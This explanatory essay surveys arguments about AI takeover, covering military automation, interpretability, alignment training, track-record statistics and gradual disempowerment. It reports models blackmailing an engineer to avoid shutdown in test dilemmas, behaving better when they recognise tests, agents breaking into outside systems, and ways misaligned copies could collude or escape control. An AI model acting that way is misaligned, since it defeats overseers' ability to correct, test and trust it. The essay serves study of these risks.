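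International rules are further off. The UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. At their review conference in November 2026, the members failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favor of such rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to the United States and Russia.

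Russia rejected even the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status they left open. Experts will keep drafting it until 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding, as 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) explains. Two of the countries with the most advanced weapons will therefore face no new limits under this convention for at least two years, unless they accept some earlier.

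### Nuclear weapons

Governments agree much more about nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use them. The statement includes no way to verify compliance, but neither country has an obvious reason to break it, because a leader who can already order a launch within minutes gains little by giving that power to a machine.

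The decision is only one of the five functions into which American doctrine divides nuclear command, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. The others include managing the forces, planning and monitoring the situation. AI could detect launches, estimate where missiles will land or draft the president's options, and a human would still make the final choice. If early warning data suggested an attack, the president might have only minutes to decide whether to launch before the missiles landed. That would leave far less time to check the machine than in the case of the Chinese ship.

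In 1983 a computerized warning system reported an American missile launch to the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who correctly judged it a false alarm and did not pass it up the chain of command. People often cite him as proof of the value of human judgment. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation adds that he knew the system was new and untested, had one alarm to weigh, and had time to doubt it. An officer today might face dozens of high-confidence alerts at once, and would have much less reason to distrust the system if it had been right for years.

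### Will armies hand over enough?

Steckler doubts that an AI system could ever take over through the military. When he commanded a company in the US armed forces, he was responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, reconnaissance drones, vehicles and small arms. He writes that a swarm of AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. The American military has more than two million troops, about 750 bases abroad and thousands of aircraft, tanks and missiles. It generally keeps this equipment under guard and off the internet, and people operate it.

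This force would become vulnerable only if the Pentagon replaced much of it with machines that don't exist yet. Steckler cites an August 2026 Carnegie Endowment study, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the US Military*, on the bottlenecks to such a change, and adds his own examples. Some cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, three decades after machine guns had made them obsolete, and nuclear command used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019. He expects the world to become more alert to the risks of AI during such a transformation.

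He accepts that a superintelligence might overcome any one obstacle but thinks it unlikely to overcome all of them. If a takeover needed five things to go wrong, and each had an even chance, all five would happen only 3% of the time. That figure assumes the five are independent, but an arms race that led a country to automate its drones would probably also lead it to automate command and cut back on testing, so the combined probability could be much higher.

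The Pentagon is trying hard to remove the delays that Steckler counts on. Hegseth wants an "AI-first" force and has ordered faster but riskier ways of buying new technology, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). In the fall he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to oversee drones and AI. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* reports that the Pentagon has sharply reduced its testing of major weapons. Some of the software is proprietary, so the Pentagon may lack the data to check how well it performs.

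Software spreads faster than hardware, since giving people access to AI takes accounts and computers rather than new tanks. *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, in The Jerusalem Post, reports that Hegseth's January 2026 strategy aims to give everyone in his department, about three million soldiers and civilian staff, access to leading AI models. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government were already using different tools under different safety standards. The guarded and crewed equipment Steckler describes offers little protection here, because crews obey orders, and AI increasingly shapes the information on which those orders are based.

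War also speeds up the adoption of new hardware. Ukraine's defense ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025, up from more than 1.5 million the year before. A country fighting for its survival can't wait decades for new equipment, and its allies and enemies study what works. Armies kept the horses in Steckler's example for 30 years, but by then battles depended on tanks and aircraft, so the remaining old equipment was a poor guide to who held power.

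These developments do not put general-purpose models in the drones themselves. The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down Our Red October Moment for AI* argues that nobody should expect a general model to do well at autonomous targeting without training for it, and that precise missions need specialized tools. A small drone also has little room for the chips that a large model needs. A general model is more likely to give orders to many specialized machines, and a force organized that way would need far fewer people to agree than today's armies do.

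### Soldiers who can refuse

Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, describes an army as a network that breaks large orders into smaller ones. "Take and hold this island" becomes a course for a ship, a time for a landing and a target for a gun. The network works because people at each level obey, but they keep a little independence. An officer can question an order that doesn't fit what she sees, carry out a reckless one slowly, or refuse one that is plainly illegal. This independence makes it hard for a single traitor, hacker or mistaken general to misdirect the whole force.

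Automation removes the independence of human subordinates one level of command at a time. The US Air Force is developing drones that fly alongside a crewed aircraft and take orders from its pilot, in place of human wingmen who might have hesitated. The next step is a lead drone that receives a goal, such as suppressing air defenses in one area, and divides the work among a swarm. Armies could in principle keep adding automated levels above that until one person commands a force made up entirely of machines. Any person or AI that gained control at the top would then control the whole force.

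Each human level in a chain of command adds another chance that an illegal order will be refused. If the order has to pass through *n* officers, and each independently refuses with probability *r*, it gets through with probability (1 − r)^n. With a 10% chance of refusal per officer, the order gets past one officer 90% of the time and past seven about 48% of the time. Real officers influence one another, so their refusals are not fully independent, but they are more independent than those of seven copies of the same model, which would probably all obey or all refuse.

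Torges thinks the danger grows as fewer people or systems control a decisive share of the force, even before the last soldier leaves. Hackers, leaders planning a coup, or the AI systems themselves, if misaligned, could exploit this concentration of control. He expects armies to move in this direction anyway, because autonomous systems are cheaper and don't tire, and because a country whose rival automates may feel forced to follow. The result would be a military version of the dependence that Cotra describes.

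Torges borrows three kinds of safeguard from nuclear states, which have long had to manage overwhelming force in the hands of a few people. Integrity of command means that weapons act only on genuine orders, which armies can check with cryptographic codes. Containment limits how much of the force any one commander or system can reach, and prevents all the systems from sharing the same weakness. Soundness of command is a check on the order itself. More than one person might have to approve a large attack, or the machines might refuse orders that fail a narrow test such as legality.

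Codes would help a lot against hackers but little against a misaligned system that already has the authority to give orders, since its orders would carry valid codes. Containment would be more useful against such a system. For example, an army could divide its drones among several unrelated models, so that a flaw in one affected only part of the force. Torges thinks commanders have good reason to adopt both measures, because both protect their own control. He may be too hopeful about containment, since armies automate partly to coordinate their forces better, and dividing a force among models that can't command each other would lose some of that coordination.

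Checks on the order itself constrain the commander, who usually has to agree to them. Torges expects resistance, and nuclear command partly supports this view, since an American president can order a launch without anyone else's consent. If machines could refuse orders, it would also be hard for a commander in battle to tell a justified refusal from a malfunction or from a misaligned system pursuing its own aims. The Pentagon tried to drop Anthropic as a supplier over restrictions on just two uses, which suggests that it would be reluctant to accept such refusals.

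## How well do people understand the systems they put in control?

People can understand a machine in three ways. They may know how its parts produce its behavior. They may be able to predict that behavior, even in new situations. Or they may know only that it has worked reliably so far.

People can know how a system works, be able to predict what it will do, or know from experience that it is reliable, and having one kind of understanding doesn't guarantee the others. Meteorologists know the physics of the atmosphere but can't say whether it will rain on a given day two months from now. Sailors used tables to predict tides long before Newton explained what causes them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years because of its record before anyone worked out how it relieves pain.

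A premise of the takeover argument is that people don't understand AI systems well enough to predict how they will act. Predictions about anything rest mainly on knowing how it works and how it has behaved in the past.

### Why developers don't know the mechanism

A conventional grid controller follows instructions that a programmer wrote. If it opens a circuit breaker at the wrong moment, an engineer can look for the faulty line of code and change it. A language model has no such line because it consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which start out random. During training, the model predicts the next word of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct word more likely. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the model writes fluently. Later training adjusts the same weights to reward good answers and completed tasks.

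Developers can look up any weight in a model, but they can't explain what the weights do together. Anthropic's researchers write of large language models in the *Transformer Circuits Thread* that "nobody really knows how they work internally". One result is that people keep finding abilities in models that nobody knew were there. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes an earlier paper by Elhage and colleagues, who observed that users and developers routinely make such discoveries years after a model is trained, and that some of the abilities are harmful.

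### What can researchers see inside a model?

One of the clearest successes in 2026 of interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, is a tool that turns a model's internal states into English. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which encode the intermediate results of its computation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another copy to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Both copies scored better when the rebuilt activation was closer to the original. Leaving out too much lowered the score, so the descriptions became more informative during training.

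Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test of the tool on a version of Claude that the company had deliberately given a hidden motive. The model behaved oddly in dozens of ways, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips, and an auditor had to find the one motive behind them all. Auditors who used the tool, without seeing the training data that had planted the motive, succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors without it, even those with other interpretability tools.

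That is at least a fourfold improvement, but the auditors still failed more than five times in six. Ten independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would find the motive at least once about 75% of the time. In a real audit, however, nobody would have an answer key to show which of several candidate answers was correct.

The descriptions can also be wrong. One included a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Researchers can catch an invented quotation by checking the text, but it is much harder to tell when the tool has invented a thought. The tool also takes a lot of computation because it generates hundreds of words or word fragments for each activation. Anthropic therefore considers it impractical for reading every step of a long transcript or for monitoring training on a large scale.

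Other researchers study a model's individual neurons, the small units that respond to particular patterns. The company Goodfire found that discarding the weakest 92% of a model's neuron activations raised its prediction error by only 2.9%, which suggests that relatively few neurons matter at any moment. As testingthewaters points out, outsiders can't tell whether this holds for leading companies' models, whose designs are secret. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons in openly available models to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

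Shone and Dunlap also tested methods meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead. A model could therefore fail a test on a dangerous subject even though it still contains the knowledge.

Nobody can yet explain the whole of a leading model's behavior from its weights, and two of the main research teams have stopped making this their priority. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on practical problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic, toward work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reason is that current models already misbehave in ways that need investigating, so the shift doesn't show that full understanding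 is impossible, though it does make full understanding less likely to arrive soon.

People can anticipate what a model will do much more easily by reading its written reasoning, but Lindsey is concerned that this reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

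### Does good behavior carry over to new situations?

Developers who can't inspect a model's aims can still train it to behave well and hope that it also does so in situations outside its training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Teaching Claude Why*. They put older Claude models in fictional dilemmas where they could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases, averaged over three kinds of dilemma.

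The researchers first tried the obvious remedy, training the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which an AI declines to misbehave. This worked poorly until they used answers that also gave ethical reasons. They then trained the model on ordinary chats in which a user faces a dilemma and the model gives advice. This worked as well as the best of the other training, with a small fraction of the tokens (words or parts of words).

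| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI declines | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI declines and gives ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on similar dilemmas improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this risky, because the test becomes worse at detecting misalignment while most of the misalignment remains. Anthropic had used such dilemmas to train the released models Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than the next models in situations very different from its training. Training on the chats about other people's dilemmas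 generalized better, and the model trained on them did best on a broader audit.

The researchers think the original problem arose because Claude had practiced safe behavior almost entirely in conversations. When it had to act through tools, they think, it fell back on what it had learned from internet text, including science fiction about AI that turns on people. In one test, it misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. In one experiment, training on stories about well-behaved AI and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

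These results are encouraging for anyone trying to make models behave well, but they also show how hard that behavior is to predict. Few operators would expect renaming a system to make it less safe. Earlier training can matter just as much. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same final alignment training, but the models adopted different values because they had previously learned from different documents.

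In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the better results from May, since some methods do generalize well. But developers mostly discover which ones by trying them, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why theirs work.

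AI can speed up the search. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), Claude agents devised training methods against ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But the agents could measure their progress because all ten faults already had benchmarks, so this approach is much less help with a fault that nobody has noticed.

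### Do people need to know the mechanism?

People rely on many things they can't explain. Surgeons have used general anesthetics since the 1840s, and scientists still debate exactly how these drugs cause unconsciousness. Armies depended on horses for thousands of years before anyone discovered neurons. Employers trust staff whose brains nobody can read. It can therefore seem unreasonable to demand a better understanding of AI.

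These examples show that people can use something safely without knowing how it works, but in these cases they had other grounds for confidence. Every dose of a drug contains the same molecule, which acts the same way whether or not the patient is in a trial. A drug's safety record can still mislead if it leaves out a group the drug harms. Drug companies sold thalidomide as a safe sedative in the late 1950s without adequate tests in pregnancy, and it caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Riders had centuries of experience with horses, whose abilities barely changed and which could not have taken control of the cavalry.

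The comparison with people is harder to dismiss, because people also deceive, behave better when watched, and occasionally stage coups. They can partly predict one another because they have similar minds and have long seen what others do with power. They also build institutions that limit the harm from misjudging someone's character. A bank may require one employee to approve a payment and another to send it, so that one dishonest employee can't empty an account.

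AI could work under similar limits, so the objection is fairly strong for a model that does one job among people who can check its work and replace it. It is weaker if AI also replaces the people who do the checking, or if both of the bank's "employees" are copies of the same model with the same flaw.

### What does a clean record prove?

Statistics can show how much confidence a record justifies. Suppose a system has the same small probability F of failing on every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − F)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

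(1 − F)^n = 0.05

For small F, this gives F ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this method to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse than human drivers, they would have to drive about 275 million miles without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years.

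A record of that length is now feasible, since Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. But the rule applies only to a record with no deaths, whoever was to blame. With one death, the cars would need about 435 million miles to support the same conclusion. Kalra and Paddock estimate that measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of just showing that it is below the human rate, would take about 8.8 billion miles if the cars were as dangerous as human drivers. That is 28 years of driving at Waymo's pace in November 2026.

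### When does a good record mislead?

The calculation assumes that future trials will resemble past ones. A hazard that arises once in 100 million miles will come up only about three times in 275 million miles, which is too few to show how well the cars handle it. For a takeover, the most important situation is one in which an AI system could seize lasting control and knows it. Nobody has a record of how AI behaves in that situation, so n is zero. Good behavior under smaller temptations is some evidence, just as a cashier's record of never stealing from the till is some evidence that she would be honest with a large sum. But that evidence is much stronger if she is honest on principle than if she is afraid of the camera, and nobody can tell which from the record alone.

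Updates create another problem, because each new version is partly a new system. If a fleet drove 6 million miles a week and received new software every two months, each version would cover about 52 million miles. Even with no deaths, those miles would rule out only death rates above 5.8 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate. Engineers can reasonably count some earlier miles if an update changes little, but to decide how many, they have to know what the update changed. That is easier to work out for a few lines of code than for billions of weights.

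Unlike a drug in a clinical trial, a model can recognize that it is being tested. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehavior was 0%. According to Nanda and colleagues, the model had become better at noticing tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Researchers then partly suppressed the internal signal associated with being tested, and misbehavior rose to about 8%.

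Anthropic has found similar suspicions in later models, using the tool that puts activations into words. In a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while writing code, such as deleting important files, there were signs that the model suspected a test 16% of the time, although it never said so. The figure was 26% on a popular coding benchmark and less than 1% in real conversations. Suspecting a test doesn't imply bad intentions, and many test scenarios look contrived. But it means that the tests don't reproduce the conditions of real use.

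If a model passes 1,000 safety tests without a failure, the 3/n rule puts an upper limit of 0.3% on its failure rate. If the model recognized 900 of them as tests and behaved better as a result, only the other 100 are informative about real use, and the limit rises to 3%. If it recognized all of them, the tests set no limit. In its September 2026 assessment of its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic concluded that its audits before release had not warned of misalignment this severe. It also concluded that building tests that represent a model's behavior in real use remains an open research problem.

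The experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 also shows why partial knowledge of how a model works is useful. The researchers couldn't explain the whole model, but they found one internal signal that was distorting the results and reduced its effect. They didn't fully suppress it, so the true rate of misbehavior may have been higher than 8%.

### How much predictability is enough?

The takeover argument requires only that people can't predict an AI's behavior reliably enough for what is at stake, even if they understand something about how it works. A shop can tolerate a customer service model that goes wrong once in a thousand conversations, because the mistakes cost it a few refunds. A country might want the AI running its electrical grid to have less than a one in a thousand chance of failing catastrophically each year. Establishing that from the grid's record alone would require about 3,000 years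 of operation without such a failure. Running 3,000 grids for one year would work just as well if their failures were independent, but copies of one model could all fail for the same reason.

Engineers don't usually rely on a system's track record alone. Aircraft makers combine test flights with knowledge of how metal cracks and engines fail, so they can estimate the risk without crashing many planes. Kalra and Paddock likewise conclude that developers of driverless cars need other evidence besides test driving. For general-purpose models, that evidence would have to come largely from interpretability and from knowing how training carries over to new situations, and neither is reliable enough yet.

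People also need less predictability from a system if they limit what it controls and keep the ability to take control back. For example, the owner of a faulty fleet of driverless taxis can take it off the road within hours. The premise is much stronger for a general-purpose model in charge of a national grid or an army, where people might be unable to undo the first failure.

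## Is control that people hand over needed for a takeover, and would it be enough?

A misaligned AI system that already ran a national grid or an army would have a large head start in any contest with people. Some people think a takeover could succeed without one, while others doubt that even a large head start would be enough.

### Could AI win without being given control?

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI systems could defeat all of humanity even if they had no bodies and were only about as clever as people. He left open whether they would want to. His argument starts with the point that training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so the company that trains the first human-level AI will have enough hardware to run a huge number of copies.

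On his figures, training takes 10^30 calculations, and running one copy takes 10^14 a second. The computing power that trained the model could therefore run it for

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

That is about 300 million years of work, which 300 million copies could do in one year. The copies would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population and outnumber the American armed forces by more than 100 to 1. They could then earn money to rent more hardware and research how to fit more copies onto each chip.

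The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Karnofsky assumed that a copy needs only a tenth of his main source's central estimate of the computing power required. Using the central estimate itself would give 30 million copies. The company might also have spent its whole budget on training, though investors would probably pay to run a model that could do any remote job.

The AI systems would need people to act for them in the physical world. Karnofsky expects them to hire, persuade, deceive or threaten human helpers, who could own property and run servers that looked like an ordinary business. Once the systems had a base that was safe from shutdown, they could build up money, allies and eventually military strength. He compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who can reach Earth only through the internet, and thinks we should worry about those people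 even though they aren't physically here.

That many copies would be very hard to hide. Nvidia's H100, a chip introduced in 2022, can perform at most about 10^15 calculations a second. Running 300 million copies would take 30 million of these chips and roughly 40 gigawatts of electricity, which is more than Britain uses on average. Newer chips are more efficient, but most of the copies would still have to run in data centers that people own and can disconnect. A hidden base might house thousands of copies, which would be enough for a formidable criminal organization but far too few to match a country.

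The helpers are another weakness in the plan, since any of them might go to the police. AI out-persuaded professionals in the experiments, which makes recruitment more plausible, and helpers who think they work for a normal company have nothing to report. But the plan still needs many people to help for a long time without anyone powerful finding out.

*AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, describes how AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organizations' computer systems that year. These incidents show little about physical power, because people kept control of the buildings, machines and electricity.

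Karnofsky doesn't expect people to hold back. In his main scenario, they put AI to work throughout the economy because it is profitable, and some of it controls robots and weapons. He thinks restraint could be even more dangerous in some ways. If companies ran few AI systems and left most of the world's computing power for other uses, one escaped system could copy itself onto a lot of hardware and face little competition. His argument holds for servers, which will run almost any program, but not for a tank that needs a crew or a power station with manual controls. Restraint about physical control would therefore still make a takeover harder.

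### What would AI need to cause extinction?

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, studied the most extreme outcome, human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician to try to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They looked at whether AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate climate change, but not at whether it would try.

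Killing everyone would be extremely difficult because people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. The team concluded that even detonating all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. The team judged that diseases and extreme warming could cause extinction in principle, but only if an AI set out to cause it and overcame immense obstacles.

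An AI system would need four things, according to the study:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the key physical systems involved
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep operating without people.

The team expects the attempt to fail if any of the four is missing. It also thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. Vermeer nevertheless opposes halting AI development, because people care a great deal about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain.

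In the study, physical control is a requirement, but the study doesn't specify how an AI system would get it. People could hand it over, or the system could break in or persuade someone to help. A handover would remove one of the obstacles. The Sociable's summary of the full report lists "enough access to critical systems" and decision-making powers among the conditions under which AI could cause considerable devastation.

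A takeover doesn't require extinction, however. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* points out that conquerors rarely kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about one in 8,000 of the country's inhabitants. An AI system that had won control this way could cause extinction later, at any pace.

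The objection is right that RAND tested something much harder than a takeover. But the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded and could occupy the country. The bombing worked as a threat because Germany had the aircraft and soldiers to follow it up. An AI system would also need forces that could carry out its threats. The example therefore suggests that a takeover might involve far fewer deaths, but not that it could succeed without physical control.

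### When would powerful AI disempower people?

The philosopher Adam Bales's *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (2024) argues that people would not automatically lose power if AI systems gained a great deal of it, because "power" has two meanings. Power-to is the ability to do many different things, and power-over is the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't. A researcher who cures cancer gains power-to from the money she earns, and her patients gain some from being healthy. Instrumental convergence gives AI systems a reason to seek power-to, so a further argument has to show why people would lose power if AI systems gained it.

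Bales distinguishes three kinds of loss. AI systems could dominate people by controlling them illegitimately, incapacitate them by taking away what they need to build good lives, or disenfranchise humanity by leaving it with little influence over the direction of civilization. People might be disenfranchised and still live well, for example if they kept the Earth while AI settled the rest of the galaxy.

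The worst outcomes depend heavily on how broad and long-term the AI systems' goals are. A trading system whose goal is to make as much money as possible, forever, has a reason to take control of everything, while one whose only goal is to give good advice on one trade in the next minute does not.

Domination also requires AI systems to be in what Bales calls a "Goldilocks zone". They must be strong enough to control people, but still have some use for human labor or face some threat from human resistance. A system far more capable than people might gain nothing by ruling them, but it might still take their land and energy.

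Finally, the AI systems would have to gain more from force than from trade. Countries often buy what they could try to seize, since wars are expensive and even the stronger side can lose. If an AI system attacked, people would fight back with AI of their own and might ally with some systems against others.

Bales also lists the handover as a separate premise, that people will voluntarily give substantial power to AI systems that pursue goals. He doesn't think every premise has to be true for people to be radically disempowered, or that disempowerment would be certain if they were all true. He considers the case fairly strong if one accepts the assumptions of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who expect vastly superhuman systems with unbounded ambitions, but he finds the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative.

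His point about trade is most convincing for the near future. Trade protects people only while they have something to sell that AI systems can't produce more cheaply themselves. If robots and software came to do nearly all work better than people, this protection would fade, and faster if people had also handed over the land, mines and power stations they might otherwise have charged for.

### Would many separate systems act together?

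People are handing control to many systems with different owners. A taxi fleet, a chip factory and an air force could each have its own AI, and none of these AIs could take over a country alone. A takeover would require enough of them to cooperate, or one of them to gain control of the rest.

Copies of the same model are the AIs most likely to conspire. They have the same weights, so each can predict fairly well what the others would do, and they might all reach the same decision without communicating. Models from different companies also learn from much of the same text, which adds to Cotra's worry that the AIs of rival armies might cooperate.

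Some evidence already suggests that agents can work together. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI's agents cooperated to compromise the AI platform Hugging Face. But they all belonged to one company, so the incident is little evidence of whether rival companies' systems would cooperate.

Copies of an AI with identical weights can still have different aims. If a buyer and a seller both use Claude to negotiate, one copy tries to lower the price and the other tries to raise it. Whether misaligned copies would cooperate depends largely on where their aims come from. Copies that each want to succeed at their own task are often rivals, but if training has given them all the same goal for the world, such as for AI to be free of human control, they have a reason to cooperate whatever their tasks are.

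Systems that wanted to cooperate would also have to trust each other. An invitation to join a plot could come from an AI system's own developer, posing as a conspirator. AI systems might inspect each other's weights or reasoning to check for sincerity. But any method that let them do so would also help developers check whether their AI was loyal, at least until the systems became much better than people at using it. Companies have a strong reason to check, since they don't want their own AI working for somebody else.

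The number of independent decisions matters more than the number of systems. Suppose that a plot needs 100 systems, that each model has a 1% chance of revealing it, and that all copies of a model make the same choice. If the systems are 100 different models that decide independently, the plot stays secret with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. If they are copies of five unrelated models, the probability is 0.99^5, or about 95%. If they are all copies of one model, it is 99%.

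Real copies are less uniform than this, because they see different things and because a model's behavior varies even when it repeats the same task, as METR's tests show. That variation helps people, since a single copy could be enough to reveal a plot. But only a few companies make the leading models, so millions of AI agents might include only a handful of independent decision-makers.

The mix could become narrower still. MIRI's *Takeover Not Required*, an essay from Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, notes that each leading company is trying to build the best model, and that customers readily switch when a better one appears. AI also makes switching cheaper by converting old data and software. If one model won most of the market, its copies could hold many important positions without needing allies. Torges's proposal to divide a military force among unrelated models would guard against this,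 and governments could apply the same idea to power stations and transport.

### Could people lose control without a plot?

AI systems might displace people without cooperating. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. If AI replaces human workers, officials and artists, this reason disappears, even if no AI system seeks power.

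In the United States, wages and other payments for labor have made up about 60% of economic output for over a century, and consumers do about 70% of the spending. Companies grow and roast coffee because people can pay for it, and most people can pay because they work. If AI did the work, the income would go to the AI's owners unless governments redistributed it on an unprecedented scale. Without that redistribution, companies would have less reason to produce what everyone else wanted.

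Governments depend on people as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. A state that needs a skilled workforce has a reason to build schools, and one that needs willing soldiers has a reason to grant them rights. A state that collected most of its taxes from AI companies and used machines for its defense could ignore its citizens at little risk to itself. Torges is concerned about the disappearance of human soldiers, who can refuse orders and are one of the last checks of this kind.

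Ideas have always needed people to spread them. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them, which limits the harm it can do. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology however many people it harmed.

People can also defend their interests deliberately by voting, going on strike or boycotting a company. Kulveit and colleagues think these methods would weaken too. Strikes work because employers need workers, and boycotts work because companies need customers' money.

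The loss could be hard to see because people could become richer even as their share of economic influence shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment and distinguish it from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment could become absolute if AI companies outbid people for land and energy, and by then people would have little left to bargain with.

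Oil-rich countries offer a rough test, since their governments can raise money without much help from most citizens. Several Gulf monarchies provide generous benefits but few political rights, as the theory predicts. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can outlast the need that helped to create them, though Norway still relies on its people for nearly everything except oil revenue.

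One objection is that people would notice what was happening and stop it. Voters could tax AI companies, reserve certain jobs for humans or require companies to share their profits. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the pressures reinforce each other. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of that profit on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which helps them replace more people. Those who resist fall behind, and each step makes the next one harder to oppose.

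The reply shows why resistance might fail, but not that it will. People still vote, earn wages and do work that companies need, so they could act while these still give them influence. Gradual disempowerment would hurt most voters, including many who once favored AI, so they would have reason to resist. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people steadily lose influence. Mass unemployment could instead lead to strikes, new governments and a collapse in investment, any of which might interrupt the process.

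It is also unclear who would end up with the power. If every AI system faithfully served its owner, the owners would gain the power that everyone else lost, so some people would still be in charge. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the owners could supervise AI closely, because it would work too fast and on too large a scale. In that case, a handover could be enough to disempower nearly everyone without any misaligned system seizing control. Making each AI system do what its owner intends would not prevent this, and Kulveit and colleagues think nobody yet has a plausible concrete plan that would.

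### Would people stop in time?

Many critics of takeover arguments expect people to have several chances to step in. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this view from books, articles and interviews. On this view, before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it have weapons of mass destruction, and then fail to switch it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful computer is "don't build one".

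Swoboda and colleagues find the checkpoints after superintelligence arrives unconvincing. Such a system could earn its own money, manipulate people and break into networks that nobody had let it use. It would foresee an attempt to switch it off, and could copy itself or embed itself so deeply in essential services that shutting it down would cause widespread damage.

They consider the first checkpoint more promising, but it works only if people recognize that they are about to build something dangerous and everyone who could build it agrees not to. New models have often surprised their developers, and experts disagree about the risk. In 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to pause training of the most powerful systems for six months, and none of the leading companies did.

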